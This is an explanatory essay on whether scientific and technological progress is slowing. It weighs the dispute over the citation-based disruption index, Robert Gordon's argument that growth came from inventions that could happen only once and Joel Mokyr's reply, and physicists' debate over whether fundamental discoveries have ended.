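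Most of these works scored 1 because the database listed no references for them. If the paper in the worked example lost its reference list, it would have no recorded predecessors. The two works that cited it together with a predecessor would count as citing it alone, the two that cited only predecessors would drop out, and its score would rise from 0.4 to 8 ÷ 8 = 1. Holst and colleagues checked 100 random papers and 100 random patents of this kind and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have references. Records with missing references make up a larger share of the data from early decades, so the average score would have fallen as record-keeping improved even if science hadn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed the works that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

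Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, conceded the plotting error but replied that their calculations had used all the data. They also criticized the data used by Holst and colleagues. The original study used Web of Science, a commercial database whose records Park and colleagues could not share, so Holst and colleagues relied largely on SciSciNet, a free alternative. Park and colleagues reported that about a fifth of the SciSciNet entries they could check were not research. These included 2.8 million editorials, obituaries and similar items, as well as 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had properly recorded the references for 45 of them.

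This is a good answer to the hand check, which is weak evidence about Web of Science. But even in Web of Science, 4.3 percent of papers score exactly 1, which is enough to matter because average scores are tiny. Park and colleagues give the average paper a score of 0.040. If 4.3 percent of papers score 1, they add 0.043 to the average by themselves, so all the other papers must average about zero. Patents that score 1 contribute only about 0.05 of an average of 0.123. That would explain why removing works that score 1 nearly erases the decline for papers but not for patents.

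Park and colleagues then ran the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references. The score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They also removed every paper without references from SciSciNet and ranked the rest by score. The average paper's rank fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. On the same scale, women's share of research teams rose by 13.6 points and team size by 28 points.

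Park and colleagues stress that all these declines are statistically significant, but with millions of papers even a trivial decline would be. They also point out that 0.082 is roughly the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. That makes the decline sound large, but Nobel-winning papers score only 0.131 on a scale that runs to 1, so the index is poor at identifying great work. Most scores are so close to zero that a small change moves a paper past a great many others.

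Removing papers with no recorded references only partly corrects the error. A paper whose record is missing half its references will usually score too high as well, though by less. If such gaps are more common in older records, part of the remaining decline is also false.

The two sides also disagree about a simulation in which Park and colleagues shuffled which paper cites which, keeping each paper's number of references and citations the same. Holst and colleagues found that the average score falls in the shuffled data almost exactly as it does in the real data, which suggests that the decline comes from the number of references and citations rather than from how researchers use earlier work. Park and colleagues answered that this was bound to happen, because shuffling preserves the count of works that cite only a paper's predecessors. When they left that count out, the score still fell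 in the real data but stayed flat in the shuffled data. That flat result is weak evidence, though, because in a randomly shuffled network of millions of papers, few papers that cite a given paper will also cite its predecessors. This version of the score should therefore be close to 1 every year.

*Nature* published the critique and the reply on August 12, 2026, almost three years after Holst and colleagues submitted theirs. According to VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, the critique by then had a more cautious title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". Vincent Ginis, who led the work, still says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but adds that this doesn't show science becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, the business school where Park now works, describes the remaining decline as large. Curry and Waltman (2026), in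 *Disruption eruption*, declined to take a side and blamed the closed database, which prevents outsiders from checking either side's results. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, Holst and colleagues say they have since reconstructed the Web of Science data, but Funk says they did it improperly.

Some of the decline in the average score is probably real, and the evidence is stronger for patents than for papers. The 90 percent figure for papers and the steady number of highly disruptive works are unreliable, because both come from data that include the disputed records.

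### Longer reference lists and a late start

Scores from 1950 and 2010 would not be comparable even with a perfect database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) argue that "citation inflation" distorts the index. More papers appear every year, and each tends to cite more works than earlier papers did. Later works are then more likely to cite a paper's predecessors, whether or not the paper has replaced them, which pushes its score toward zero. When they reanalyzed 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 and adjusted for this inflation, the trend was no larger than noise. The Economist reports that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

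Wu and colleagues object that the steepest decline came before 1995, and that Petersen's team dropped every paper with fewer than ten references, which could remove disruptive work. Both objections are fair, but Wu and colleagues concede a good deal to Petersen with the first, because people asking whether science is slowing down care most about recent decades.

The patent data have a different problem. Jeffrey Macher, Christian Rutzer and Rolf Weder, in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (2023), criticized the 2023 study for leaving out many patent citations. The study's patents start in 1976, so a patent from 1980 loses its references to anything from before 1976 and appears to have few predecessors. Two accounts of their corrected results differ in emphasis but can both be true. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), an earlier version of the work by Petersen's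 team, reports an increasing rate of disruption in several patent fields central to information technology. Wu and colleagues report that the overall decline persists but is smaller, and that the number of highly disruptive patents rebounded after 2008, especially in information technology.

### The 105 studies

Wu and colleagues inventoried 105 studies of whether innovation is becoming less disruptive. They collected all 1,587 works that cite any of four influential papers on the subject and added more by hand. They then kept the studies with original evidence of a trend over time, including preprints and theses. The large majority report a decline in disruptiveness.

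The inventory started from four papers, including the 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk, who are three of the inventory's five authors. Their involvement shows in the summaries of their critics. For example, the entry on Holst and colleagues reports that their regressions still find a significant decline but omits their conclusion that faulty records caused it.

The 105 studies are also not all independent. Twenty used the Microsoft Academic Graph database, and seven used SciSciNet, which derives from it. Holst and colleagues found that the decline in Microsoft Academic Graph almost disappears when papers that score exactly 1 are removed. If the studies share an error, adding more of them will not correct it. The most useful study may be Xiang Yu, Talal Rahwan and Tao Jia's analysis of 114 million papers. They found a decline in several databases, including Web of Science, after checking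 for both missing references and citation inflation.

Disruptiveness has not fallen in every field. In AI research the average score fell from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning became dominant. Scores also rose in fetal surgery, and economics papers that use machine learning began to score higher than other economics papers after 2010. Wu and colleagues think these exceptions count against the idea that the decline is an error in the data, because an error would show up in every field. That is reasonable, but the quality of records also differs between fields. Unlike AI papers, AI patents seem to have become less disruptive over the past two decades in nearly all subfields.

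### Evidence that uses no citations

Wu and colleagues put particular weight on studies that don't rely on citation data. The strongest such study of technology is an analysis of the wording of American patents by Donald Bowen and coauthors. They estimate that the average patent's potential to be disruptive has fallen since 1950, and that by 2010 it was about a quarter of its peak. Park and colleagues had also tested their 2023 result by looking at words, expecting disruptive work to introduce new vocabulary.

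Other text-based measures give mixed results. When Alex Yang compared the disruption index of patents with a text-based measure of breakthroughs, the index fell steadily, while the text measure rose and fell with the economy. In RMIT's *Are we living through an era of extraordinary technological progress*, finance professor Edward Podolski describes how his research group in Melbourne used language-processing software to classify more than 11 million American patents from 1969 to 2024. The group counted a patent as radical if it was a genuinely novel advance and as pioneering if it introduced terms or concepts that others later adopted widely. The total number of patents grew exponentially, but the number of radical and pioneering patents leveled off in the early 2000s and declined in some fields.

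A plateau is a milder result than a 90 percent decline. It also starts about thirty years later than the slowdown that the stagnation claim describes, though it fits the productivity slowdown after 2004. Results for the latest years are the least reliable because new terms need time to catch on, and those in a 2022 patent have had very little. Podolski's group found a surge of radical and pioneering patents on neural networks between 2015 and 2019, followed by a return to earlier levels. But AI systems became much more capable after 2019, so either the measure misses much of what matters in AI or the advances built on existing ideas.

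Some of the other evidence that doesn't rely on citations addresses different questions. James Bessen and coauthors found that leading American firms became more likely to lose their position from 1970 until the late 1990s and then much less likely after about 2000. The later change may be bad for competition, but the timing doesn't match the disruption index, which fell throughout. Wu and colleagues also list studies of car models, mobile phones, Brazilian *forró* songs and Japanese woodblock prints. These show that early works in a genre or product line tend to differ most from what came before, as one would expect, but they are little guide to the pace of technology as a whole.

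### Whether a low score means less progress

The index measures whether a piece of work displaces its predecessors, which useful work often doesn't do. Suppose a chemist halves the cost of making a vaccine. Later papers that cite the cheaper method will probably also cite the paper that introduced the vaccine, which would give the method a score below zero. Yet it might save more lives than many disruptive papers.

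Great discoveries can also fail to displace earlier work. *The Disruptors*, a 2023 blog post about the study, points out that Newtonian physics remained central after Einstein, and that students and bridge builders still use it. Quantum mechanics had almost no detailed theory to replace, because no earlier theory explained the inside of the atom.

Work that isn't especially good can also score high. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarizes a paper on the social sciences by Jens Newig and thirteen coauthors, who think progress in those fields is cumulative anyway. They found that a high score there usually reflects something like noise, such as an old idea under a new label, missing citations, or neighboring subfields that ignore each other.

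*Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) proposes two main tests for a disruption index. The index should identify papers that independent evidence shows to be highly disruptive, and it should do so better than a simple citation count. The paper applies its framework to several widely studied indices and finds substantial limitations in each. In an interview quoted in *Meta Morsels 3* (Curry, 2026), Funk himself told a science writer that he would welcome measures that don't use citation data, which he called "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

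The timing of the decline also makes it harder to use as evidence of stagnation. According to Wu and colleagues, one study of the life sciences found a steep fall in disruptiveness between 1930 and 1950, then scores close to zero for about fifty years after 1970, with modest growth since 2000. The large studies of all fields put the steepest fall between 1945 and 1990. By Gordon's figures, American productivity grew fastest between 1920 and 1970, so much of the fall took place while technology was transforming the economy faster than before or since. A lag of several decades between research and its use could explain the mismatch, but the length of the lag would have to be chosen to fit the data.

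## Inventions that could happen only once

Robert Gordon's explanation of the slowdown also relies on a long lag. He thinks the most important inventions of modern times arrived between about 1870 and 1900 and took until about 1970 to transform American life. Growth then slowed because the country had finished putting them to use, and most of the gains could happen only once.

Gordon bases his doubts about endless growth on income per person in the leading economy since 1300, using Britain until 1906 and the United States from then on. British income per person grew by about 0.2 percent a year in the four centuries before 1700, a rate that doubles income in about 350 years. Growth rose gradually after 1750, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and has fallen since. Gordon ties this rise and fall to three industrial revolutions. The first, between 1750 and 1830, brought steam engines,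 cotton spinning and early railroads. The second, between 1870 and 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water. The third brought computers from about 1960.

In Gordon's account, each industrial revolution starts with a few basic inventions, and people then spend decades finding further uses for them. Electric light and a workable internal combustion engine appeared within three months of each other in late 1879. Elevators, household appliances, trucks, suburbs and supermarkets followed, and had reached urban America by 1929. Television, air conditioning and the interstate highways had their main effects by 1970. Output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1891 to 1972, and Gordon credits most of that growth to these decades of follow-up inventions. After 1970 only second-round improvements remained, such as regional jets, ring roads around cities, and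 central air conditioning in place of window units.

Growth within those 81 years doesn't fit the account neatly. Income per person grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, just when electricity, cars and plumbing were having their greatest initial impact in the cities. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects faulty measurement. He said on unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 360* that growth was by far the fastest between 1929 and 1948, which he attributes partly to technology developed in the 1930s and partly to military spending.

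### Gains with a ceiling

Gordon sorts the great inventions into five clusters:

- Electricity brought light, elevators, power tools and household appliances.
- The internal combustion engine replaced the horse, which cost about as much to keep for a year as to buy and left 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. By 1926, 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned a car.
- Running water, indoor plumbing and central heating removed some of the hardest housework. An 1886 survey found that the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or nearly 200 pounds a day.
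- Chemistry supplied petroleum products, plastics and medicines.
- Communications and entertainment gained the telephone, the phonograph, popular photography, radio and motion pictures.

Several clusters of inventions together made people healthier. Clean water, refrigerated milk and streets without horses were already lengthening lives before antibiotics arrived in the 1930s and 1940s. Life expectancy rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second.

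Many of these gains have a natural end point. Gordon's figures for travel speed, indoor temperature and the move to cities show this, as do his later figures for infant deaths.

| What changed | Before | After | What is left to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel speed | 25 mph by intercity train in 1870 | 550 mph by Boeing 707 in 1958 | Airliners have become no faster since |
| Indoor temperature | Freezing in winter, stifling in summer | 72°F (22°C) all year | Almost nothing |
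| Share of Americans living in cities | 25 percent | 80 percent | At most 20 points |
| Babies who die in infancy | 22 percent in 1890 | Less than 1 percent | Less than 1 point |

Some of the limits in the table are firmer than others. Nobody wants a living room at 90 degrees, the urban share can't pass 100 percent, and infant deaths can't fall below zero. In these three cases Gordon is right that most of the gain is over. Speed is a weaker example. A plane would have to fly at about 12,000 miles an hour to repeat the gain since 1870, but planes can fly at twice the speed of a 707, as Concorde did from 1976 to 2003. Speed has stalled partly because airlines fly more slowly than in 1958 to save fuel, as Gordon himself says, and partly because of American law on supersonic flight.

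Communication is harder to judge. Gordon told the IMF's magazine that the telegraph made communication instant in 1844 and that people have only refined it since (Wellisz, 2017, *悲观的预言家*, "Prophet of Pessimism"). He is right about delay, but people can now send far more information. When workers completed the first railroad across America in 1869, the telegraph carried the news as a single word, "Done". A video call is no faster, but it lets a doctor examine a rash from another continent.

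Much of the disagreement with Gordon is over whether inventors can keep opening new dimensions of life to improvement, since each of his ceilings applies to only one. In 1870 nobody would have listed the speed of calculation among the things worth improving. The ceilings explain why the growth of 1920–70 can't return through the same improvements, but they don't rule out comparable growth from new ones. Gordon's case against that possibility rests on his judgment of the inventions that came after 1970, above all the computer.

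### Why computing did less

Businesses began using computers to save labor long before the internet. By 1960 telephone companies were producing bills from punch cards, General Motors introduced the first industrial robot in 1961, and by 1980 bar-code scanners and cash machines were spreading. Productivity growth slowed anyway. Gordon agrees with the economist Daniel Sichel and others that computers were then too small a part of the country's equipment to affect overall productivity growth.

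The burst of productivity growth from computing was short. Gordon dates it to 1996–2004 in his 2012 paper and to 1994–2004 in his 2016 book, so by his account it lasted eight to ten years, compared with eight decades for the great inventions. By 2012, output per hour was about 9 percent above its 1972–96 trend, a gain Gordon credits to computers and the internet. That gain offset only about 13 percent of what the economy had lost by falling behind its 1948–72 trend.

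Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, gives two reasons for the slowdown. First, the changes in office work were one-time gains. Libraries and car-parts dealers could move their paper catalogs onto screens only once, and Google, Amazon and Wikipedia had taken their present form by 2006. Second, the digital revolution had less effect on industries that handle physical things, such as construction, mining and transportation, or on education and health care, whereas electricity and the engine had transformed nearly everything. After about 2002, in his view, inventors turned to phones and tablets, which give people new things to enjoy but replace little labor.

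This account doesn't explain why productivity growth slowed in Western Europe and the richest economies of East Asia during the decade of the American burst, even though they bought the same computers. Gordon says the reasons "are not well understood". If the technology alone had caused the burst, those countries should have had one too, so something particular to America must have helped to start the American burst and may have helped to end it.

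His boundaries between revolutions also favor the older one. He counts television and air conditioning as products of the 1870–1900 inventions, although regular television broadcasting began in 1946. He counts computers as a new revolution, although they run on electricity and grew partly out of telephone research. Someone who drew the lines elsewhere would get a shorter great wave and a longer digital one.

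In his best-known argument, Gordon asks audiences to choose between two options. In option A, they keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, but can use nothing invented since. In option B, they keep everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad but give up running water and indoor toilets, so they must haul water in, carry waste out and use an outhouse. Audiences laugh because nearly everyone prefers A. Gordon admits he hasn't tried it on an audience of 15-year-olds.

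The choice shows how much GDP leaves out, but it proves less about the pace of invention than it seems to. It compares ten years of new devices with an invention that took four decades to spread through American cities. It also measures what people would least like to lose, which doesn't show where progress should come from. Most people would give up the iPad before salt, for example. A fairer test would compare what ten years added in each era, such as 1900–1910 and 2002–12, and the answer would be less obvious.

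### The six headwinds

Gordon's gloomiest number, growth of 0.2 percent a year, has nothing to do with inventions that happen only once. It comes from six "headwinds", forces that he expects to hold back incomes however well innovation goes. His "exercise in subtraction" starts from 1.8 percent, the growth of output per person in 1987–2007. That starting point assumes that innovation goes on contributing as much as it did in those two decades, which Gordon considers optimistic because they include the internet boom. He then takes away one headwind after another:

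| Headwind | Growth left, % a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Baby boomers retire | 1.6 |
| Education levels stop rising | 1.4 |
| Inequality keeps growing | 0.9 |
| Globalization removes middle-income jobs | 0.7 |
| Energy taxes rise | 0.5 |
| Households and government repay debt | 0.2 |

The first three rows of the table give growth in output per person, while the rest give growth in consumption for the bottom 99 percent of earners. So even if every subtraction is right, output per person could grow considerably faster than 0.2 percent a year. Gordon also says that the particular numbers don't matter. He chose 0.2 percent for "shock value", because it matches British growth between 1300 and 1700.

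Gordon's later work changes two of his subtractions. He took off half a point for inequality, using tax data in which the bottom 99 percent had fallen behind the average by 0.55 points a year from 1993 to 2008. In 2018 he reported better estimates that include benefits and all taxes. In these, even the bottom 90 percent, who should have fallen further behind than the bottom 99, trailed by only 0.25 points a year between 2000 and 2014. The 0.2 points he took off for retirement, however, looks too small. Hours per adult fell by 0.62 percent a year between 2006 and 2016, mostly because the population aged.

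### Waves of breakthrough patents

If Gordon is right that growth comes in bursts, important inventions should cluster in time. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) looked for clusters in the text of more than nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010. They couldn't use citations, because patent documents have recorded them consistently only since 1947. Bell's 1876 telephone patent received its first recorded citation in 1956 and had ten by 2018, one fewer than a 2002 patent for a method of swinging on a swing.

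They measured instead how closely the wording of each patent resembles that of others. Words that were rare in patents up to that time count for more, so "alternating current" weighs heavily in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 and would weigh little in a patent from 1990. An important patent should resemble later patents but not earlier ones:

importance = total similarity to patents of the next ten years ÷ total similarity to patents of the previous five years

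They then subtracted each year's average score from the scores of that year's patents, called the top tenth of all patents breakthroughs, and counted breakthroughs per head of population. The count peaks in three waves, in 1870–80, in 1920–35, and from 1985 to the end of the data. The first wave includes the telephone and electric lighting, the second plastics and other chemicals, and the third computing, genetics and telecommunications. A typical-sized increase in the count also went with productivity growth that was between half a percentage point and 2 points a year faster over the following ten years.

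These results support Gordon's view that breakthroughs bunch together, as they do seem to, but they fit less well with a single great cluster. The 1920–35 wave came about half a century after the first, so some of the growth of 1950–70 probably came from fairly new inventions rather than the long follow-up to the breakthroughs of 1879. Three waves in 140 years also make a fourth easier to imagine.

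Poets&Quants (2019) reports that Kelly and his coauthors agree with Gordon that productivity growth has slowed but consider the current wave comparable to the earlier booms. Their method is better at dating waves than at comparing their size. Subtracting each year's average removes changes in language, but it would also hide a general fall in the importance of patents. Patents per person also rose steeply after 1980, which would raise the number of breakthroughs per person even if the share of patents that qualified stayed the same. Patents per person were flat from 1870 to 1930, so increased patenting can't explain the first wave or most of the second. Kelly and his coauthors also warn that a rush to patent in one field, as happened with software, can make that field's patents look influential.

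Breakthroughs can become more numerous while the average patent becomes less original. This may also explain why the breakthrough count conflicts with Donald Bowen's analysis of patent wording, which found that the average patent's disruptive potential has fallen since 1950. Even so, a third wave as large as the others is hard to reconcile with the productivity record. A large number of breakthroughs up to 2010 should have been followed by fast productivity growth in the 2010s, but growth was slow.

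### Mokyr's ladders

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, is Gordon's colleague at Northwestern and his best-known opponent. The two debated in New York around 2013. In Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, a podcast transcript from November 2026, the economist Luigi Zingales recalls that Gordon thought the economy had picked the low-hanging fruit. Mokyr answered that science keeps building taller ladders and that the fruit higher up may be better.

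New research tools can make further inventions possible. Microscopes let nineteenth-century scientists see bacteria, which opened a field of medicine that nobody could have planned from the remedies of the time. PCR, a method of rapidly copying stretches of DNA, did something similar for genetics, and its patents rank in the top 1 percent by the measure of Kelly and his coauthors. On this view, today's technology is a poor guide to what remains to be invented, because future tools will reveal possibilities that present ones can't. Mokyr says the past 250 years offer "no evidence whatsoever" that people will ever run out of ideas.

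Gordon doesn't claim that inventors will run out of ideas. In 2018 he called the pace of innovation "frenetic" and pointed out that the number of American patents issued rose by 27.9 percent between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades. He doubts only that the new ideas raise productivity as much as earlier ones did. A gene therapy for a rare disease, for example, may be a scientific triumph and hardly change output per hour. The historical record Mokyr cites therefore counters a stronger claim than the one Gordon makes. Mokyr's argument that better scientific tools bring harder inventions within reach does address Gordon's claim, but only if those inventions have larger effects, and so far the evidence for that is mostly about science, not output.

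Mokyr predicted that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the century and a half since the Civil War. Gordon took "foreseeable" to mean 50 years and estimated the growth this would require. Output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1865, so fitting 150 years of growth into 50 would take about 6 percent a year.

Both parts of this calculation are open to question. Gordon chose the 50-year horizon, and a 100-year horizon would require productivity growth of 3 percent rather than 6. The calculation also uses output per hour, while Mokyr wrote about changes in life. Gordon insists elsewhere that output figures miss much of what the great inventions did for people. If so, a future invention could also change life a great deal without productivity growing at 6 percent.

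Hindsight is a separate problem for Gordon. More than a century of use has shown which inventions of the 1870s and 1880s mattered, but the inventions of the past twenty years have not had that test. He himself cites an 1876 Western Union memo that dismissed the telephone as having too many shortcomings to be a serious means of communication. An economist listing the great inventions in 1885 would have left out many of those on Gordon's list.

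The patent study allows a rough check on how much hindsight matters. It took about 250 historically significant patents from published lists, which are themselves products of hindsight, and looked up how each had scored on text alone. On average these patents outscored 74 percent of all patents. So about ten years of later patents was usually enough to spot an important invention, though pasteurization and Morse code scored in the bottom fifth. Hindsight therefore makes Gordon's comparison unfair to recent inventions, but correcting for it probably wouldn't turn a weak period into a strong one. Hindsight doesn't affect the productivity figures, because statisticians compile them without deciding which inventions were great.

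### How the forecasts have done

In October 2006, before the financial crisis, Gordon forecast that American output per person would grow by 1.4 percent a year from 2007 to 2027, down from 1.8 percent over the previous two decades. The forecast allowed for retirement and education but not for the other four headwinds. Gordon called this outlook dismal, but it was probably too optimistic. By early 2012 output per person was 8 or 9 percent below his forecast. His later figures, which divide output by the population aged 16 and over, show growth of only 0.35 percent a year between 2006 and 2016. To average 1.4 percent over the twenty years, output per person would have to grow by more than 2 percent a year in the second decade, close to the pace of 1920–70.

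But the miss is not much evidence for his theory of invention. He deliberately left the crisis out of the forecast, so a shortfall that began with the crisis can't confirm the theory. Growth in output per person was 1.40 percentage points a year lower after 2006 than in 1970–2006. Slower productivity growth accounts for 0.78 points of that drop, and shorter working hours, which belong with the headwinds, account for the other 0.62.

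Productivity is the better test, and Gordon's record on it is mixed. In 2012 he judged that the digital burst was over and that output per hour was growing by about 1.3 percent a year. The slow growth lasted through 2019, as he expected. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that he put the average for the 2010s at 1.1 percent when he made his bet with Erik Brynjolfsson. He bet against an average above 1.8 percent in the 2020s, but so far business productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year. Utilization-adjusted TFP, which is closer to what his theory is about, has hardly recovered.

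His views on artificial intelligence have changed little. In 2018 he wrote that AI had been steadily replacing workers for two decades, citing airline websites and Amazon's book recommendations. On the podcast, after the release of ChatGPT, he argued that AI would have only a minor effect on people who produce goods in mines, farms and factories, because they work with objects, not text or images. In March 2025 he told Marketplace that AI is "not going to be a revolution". He said that twenty years of smartphones and apps had brought modest gains, minor next to those from trucks replacing horses and airplanes replacing trains. He also doubted that AI could automate a large enough share of tasks to matter much, but he was judging the AI of early 2025, and later systems may prove him wrong.

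Some economists who once disagreed with Gordon now sound similar to him. In a 2018 paper, Gordon mocked Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for predicting, in his summary, that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear within twenty years, and noted that the economy had added 10.1 million jobs in the first four. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey writes that the country would be fortunate if AI matched even the brief burst of productivity growth that computers produced. Gordon told Marketplace that he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

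## Whether the great discoveries of physics are behind us

Gordon's argument is about inventions that could happen only once, and some physicists think the same of the discoveries behind those inventions. In a 1967 book, the physicist Richard Feynman compared finding the fundamental laws of nature to discovering America, because "you only discover it once". The science writer John Horgan quotes the passage in Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries* to support his own view that the great age of discovery is over.

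An end to discovery in physics would explain slower innovation only if four claims hold:

1. Modern technology rests on a few fundamental discoveries. Generators and radio depend on electromagnetism, computer chips and lasers on quantum mechanics, and reactors on nuclear physics.
2. Physicists now know the laws that govern ordinary matter.
3. Any laws they have yet to find matter only at energies or distances with no practical use.
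4. Inventors can therefore only refine what earlier physics made possible, and refinement brings smaller and smaller gains.

The claims about physics have good evidence behind them. The claims about technology have much less.

### Why new laws should leave ordinary matter alone

Sean Carroll (2021), a physicist then at the California Institute of Technology, argues in detail in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists know the laws behind everything people meet in ordinary life, including sunlight and the nuclear reactions that produce it. He doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, since nobody knows what dark matter is, for example.

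His argument relies on effective field theory, which describes nature accurately up to a chosen energy without requiring knowledge of what happens above it. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out that Isaac Newton did something similar in 1687, when he treated the planets as points and described their orbits accurately without knowing anything about their insides. *Cambridge Lectures on The Standard Model* (2024) likewise remarks that nobody needs a quantum theory of gravity to describe a cup of tea.

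Energy is the natural scale because probing smaller distances takes more energetic particles. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV). Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and fusing two heavy forms of hydrogen releases about 18 million eV. Carroll sets a generous upper limit for everyday life at 1 billion eV. Experiments at accelerators such as the Large Hadron Collider have tested the known laws up to about 100 billion eV per particle collision.

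Laws that take over above 100 billion eV could still have faint effects below it. Effective field theory allows physicists to estimate how faint:

relative size of an unknown effect ≈ (energy of the process ÷ highest tested energy)ⁿ, with *n* at least 1

For a chemical reaction at 10 eV, even the largest of these effects, with *n* = 1, would be about one part in ten billion. For the fusion reaction it would be about two parts in ten thousand, and with *n* = 2 it would be three parts in a hundred million. The estimate assumes that no unknown effect is enormously strong for some other reason. Carroll says this assumption holds where physicists know the full theory and can check.

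An undiscovered particle could also play a part in ordinary matter, but only if it interacts with that matter. Quantum field theory implies that physicists could then create it by colliding ordinary particles. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, experimenters measured the decay of a particle called the Z boson, which would decay faster if there were more kinds of light particle for it to decay into. Their result implies 2.984 kinds of neutrino, give or take 0.008, and the known laws include three. This rules out an unknown light particle that interacts as strongly as a neutrino does. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly thousand billion billion that pass through a person in a lifetime, about one hits an atom.

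Experiments also rule out any new force stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimeter. At a thousandth of a millimeter, a force a billion times stronger than gravity could still exist, but electromagnetism would overwhelm it.

Carroll thinks the last fundamental discovery that engineers put to use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle found in 1947. Particles still to be found either take a multibillion-dollar accelerator to make and then decay almost at once, or pass through matter too easily to be controlled.

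### "That's what they thought then"

Physicists have expected the end of physics before. When Max Planck was a student in the 1870s, a professor told him that theoretical physics was approaching the perfection geometry had long had, according to Schwichtenberg's *There is still plenty of low-hanging fruit in science*. Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, passed on another physicist's remark that future truths would lie in "the sixth place of decimals". Project Syndicate's *The End of Physics* reports that eminent people were declaring physics finished in 1890. The discovery of X-rays and radioactivity proved them wrong within a decade, and Planck helped to start quantum theory.

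Horgan replies in Discover's *The Final Frontier* that some of these stories are false or exaggerated. The one about a patent official who quit because everything had been invented is false. He adds that foolish predictions in the past don't make every later prediction foolish. That is true, but it isn't a reason to trust the new ones.

Carroll does give a reason, in his 2010 blog post *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*. In 1900, the claim would have been easy to refute, because physics couldn't explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid. Carroll challenges critics to name one everyday phenomenon that conflicts with today's laws, and says there are none. Physicists also couldn't tell from Newton's law of gravity where it would fail, whereas they can estimate from an effective field theory the energies at which it might. So the claim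 is much better supported now than it was in 1890.

It still depends on assumptions that Carroll lists, including quantum mechanics itself and the principle that distant events don't affect each other directly. If one of these failed in ordinary conditions, his estimates would fail too.

### Exhaustion, new materials or bad methods

Horgan thinks physics has succeeded so well that another revolution is unlikely. In his 1997 talk, *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, he argued that scientists had already drawn an essentially true map of reality, from quarks to galaxies, so physicists who want a revolution must speculate about things nobody can test. His main example is string theory, which describes all matter and forces as vibrations of tiny strings. Observing the strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light-years around.

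In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of physics by 2020, and he won the bet. But in *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) is more hopeful. He thinks quantum computers might restart the exchange between theory and experiment that drove physics in the early twentieth century.

Leo Kadanoff, a physicist at the University of Chicago, told Horgan that nothing in recent decades compared with relativity, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA. Once scientists have shown that the world obeys laws, he said, "you can't do that again". In a 1992 essay quoted by Today in Science History, he also predicted that nothing physicists did would stop the decline in their numbers, funding and social value.

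Robbert Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute for Advanced Study, rejects the idea that physics is finished. In Quanta Magazine's *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020), he points to gravitational waves, which physicists first detected in 2015, and to the dark matter and dark energy that make up 95 percent of the universe. He mainly argues that knowing the laws of nature doesn't mean knowing everything they make possible, just as knowing the rules of chess doesn't make anyone a grandmaster. Physicists can now invent a law of behavior and then design a material that obeys it. He expects science to move from studying "what is" to "what could be".

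Peter Woit (2020), a mathematician and critic of string theory, replied in a blog post of the same title that Dijkgraaf was implicitly agreeing with Horgan. In 1996 two leading string theorists had answered Horgan by promising that accelerators would soon test their ideas, but Woit thought Dijkgraaf was moving on from the search for new fundamental laws. Woit also thinks the 95 percent figure exaggerates how much is unknown, since dark energy seems to involve only one unexplained number.

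Woit is probably right about Dijkgraaf's essay, but the dispute matters less for innovation than for physics. A new material can be just as useful to an engineer whether or not the research behind it counts as fundamental.

Sabine Hossenfelder, a German theoretical physicist, agrees with Horgan that the foundations of physics have stagnated but blames physicists' methods. Hossenfelder (2019), in *The crisis in physics is not only about physics*, argues that as experiments became more expensive, physicists ran fewer of them and made fewer accidental discoveries. They therefore didn't get the new technology that would have made experiments cheaper. Meanwhile, she says, theorists wrote papers about particles that nobody had any reason to expect. She wants them to work on contradictions within existing theories, which she says have reliably led to breakthroughs.

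Her account partly overlaps with Horgan's. The circle starts because the foundations of physics became harder to test as the field advanced, which is part of what Horgan means by being a victim of success. So better methods might speed up discovery without bringing back the pace of the 1920s.

She disagrees more sharply with Carroll. In Cosmos' *Who's killing physics?*, she argues that physicists are wrong to assume that future discoveries in physics will be useless. Quantum mechanics doesn't explain what counts as a measurement, and she expects a better theory to replace it. Since all modern electronics depends on quantum mechanics, she thinks a revision would almost certainly affect technology.

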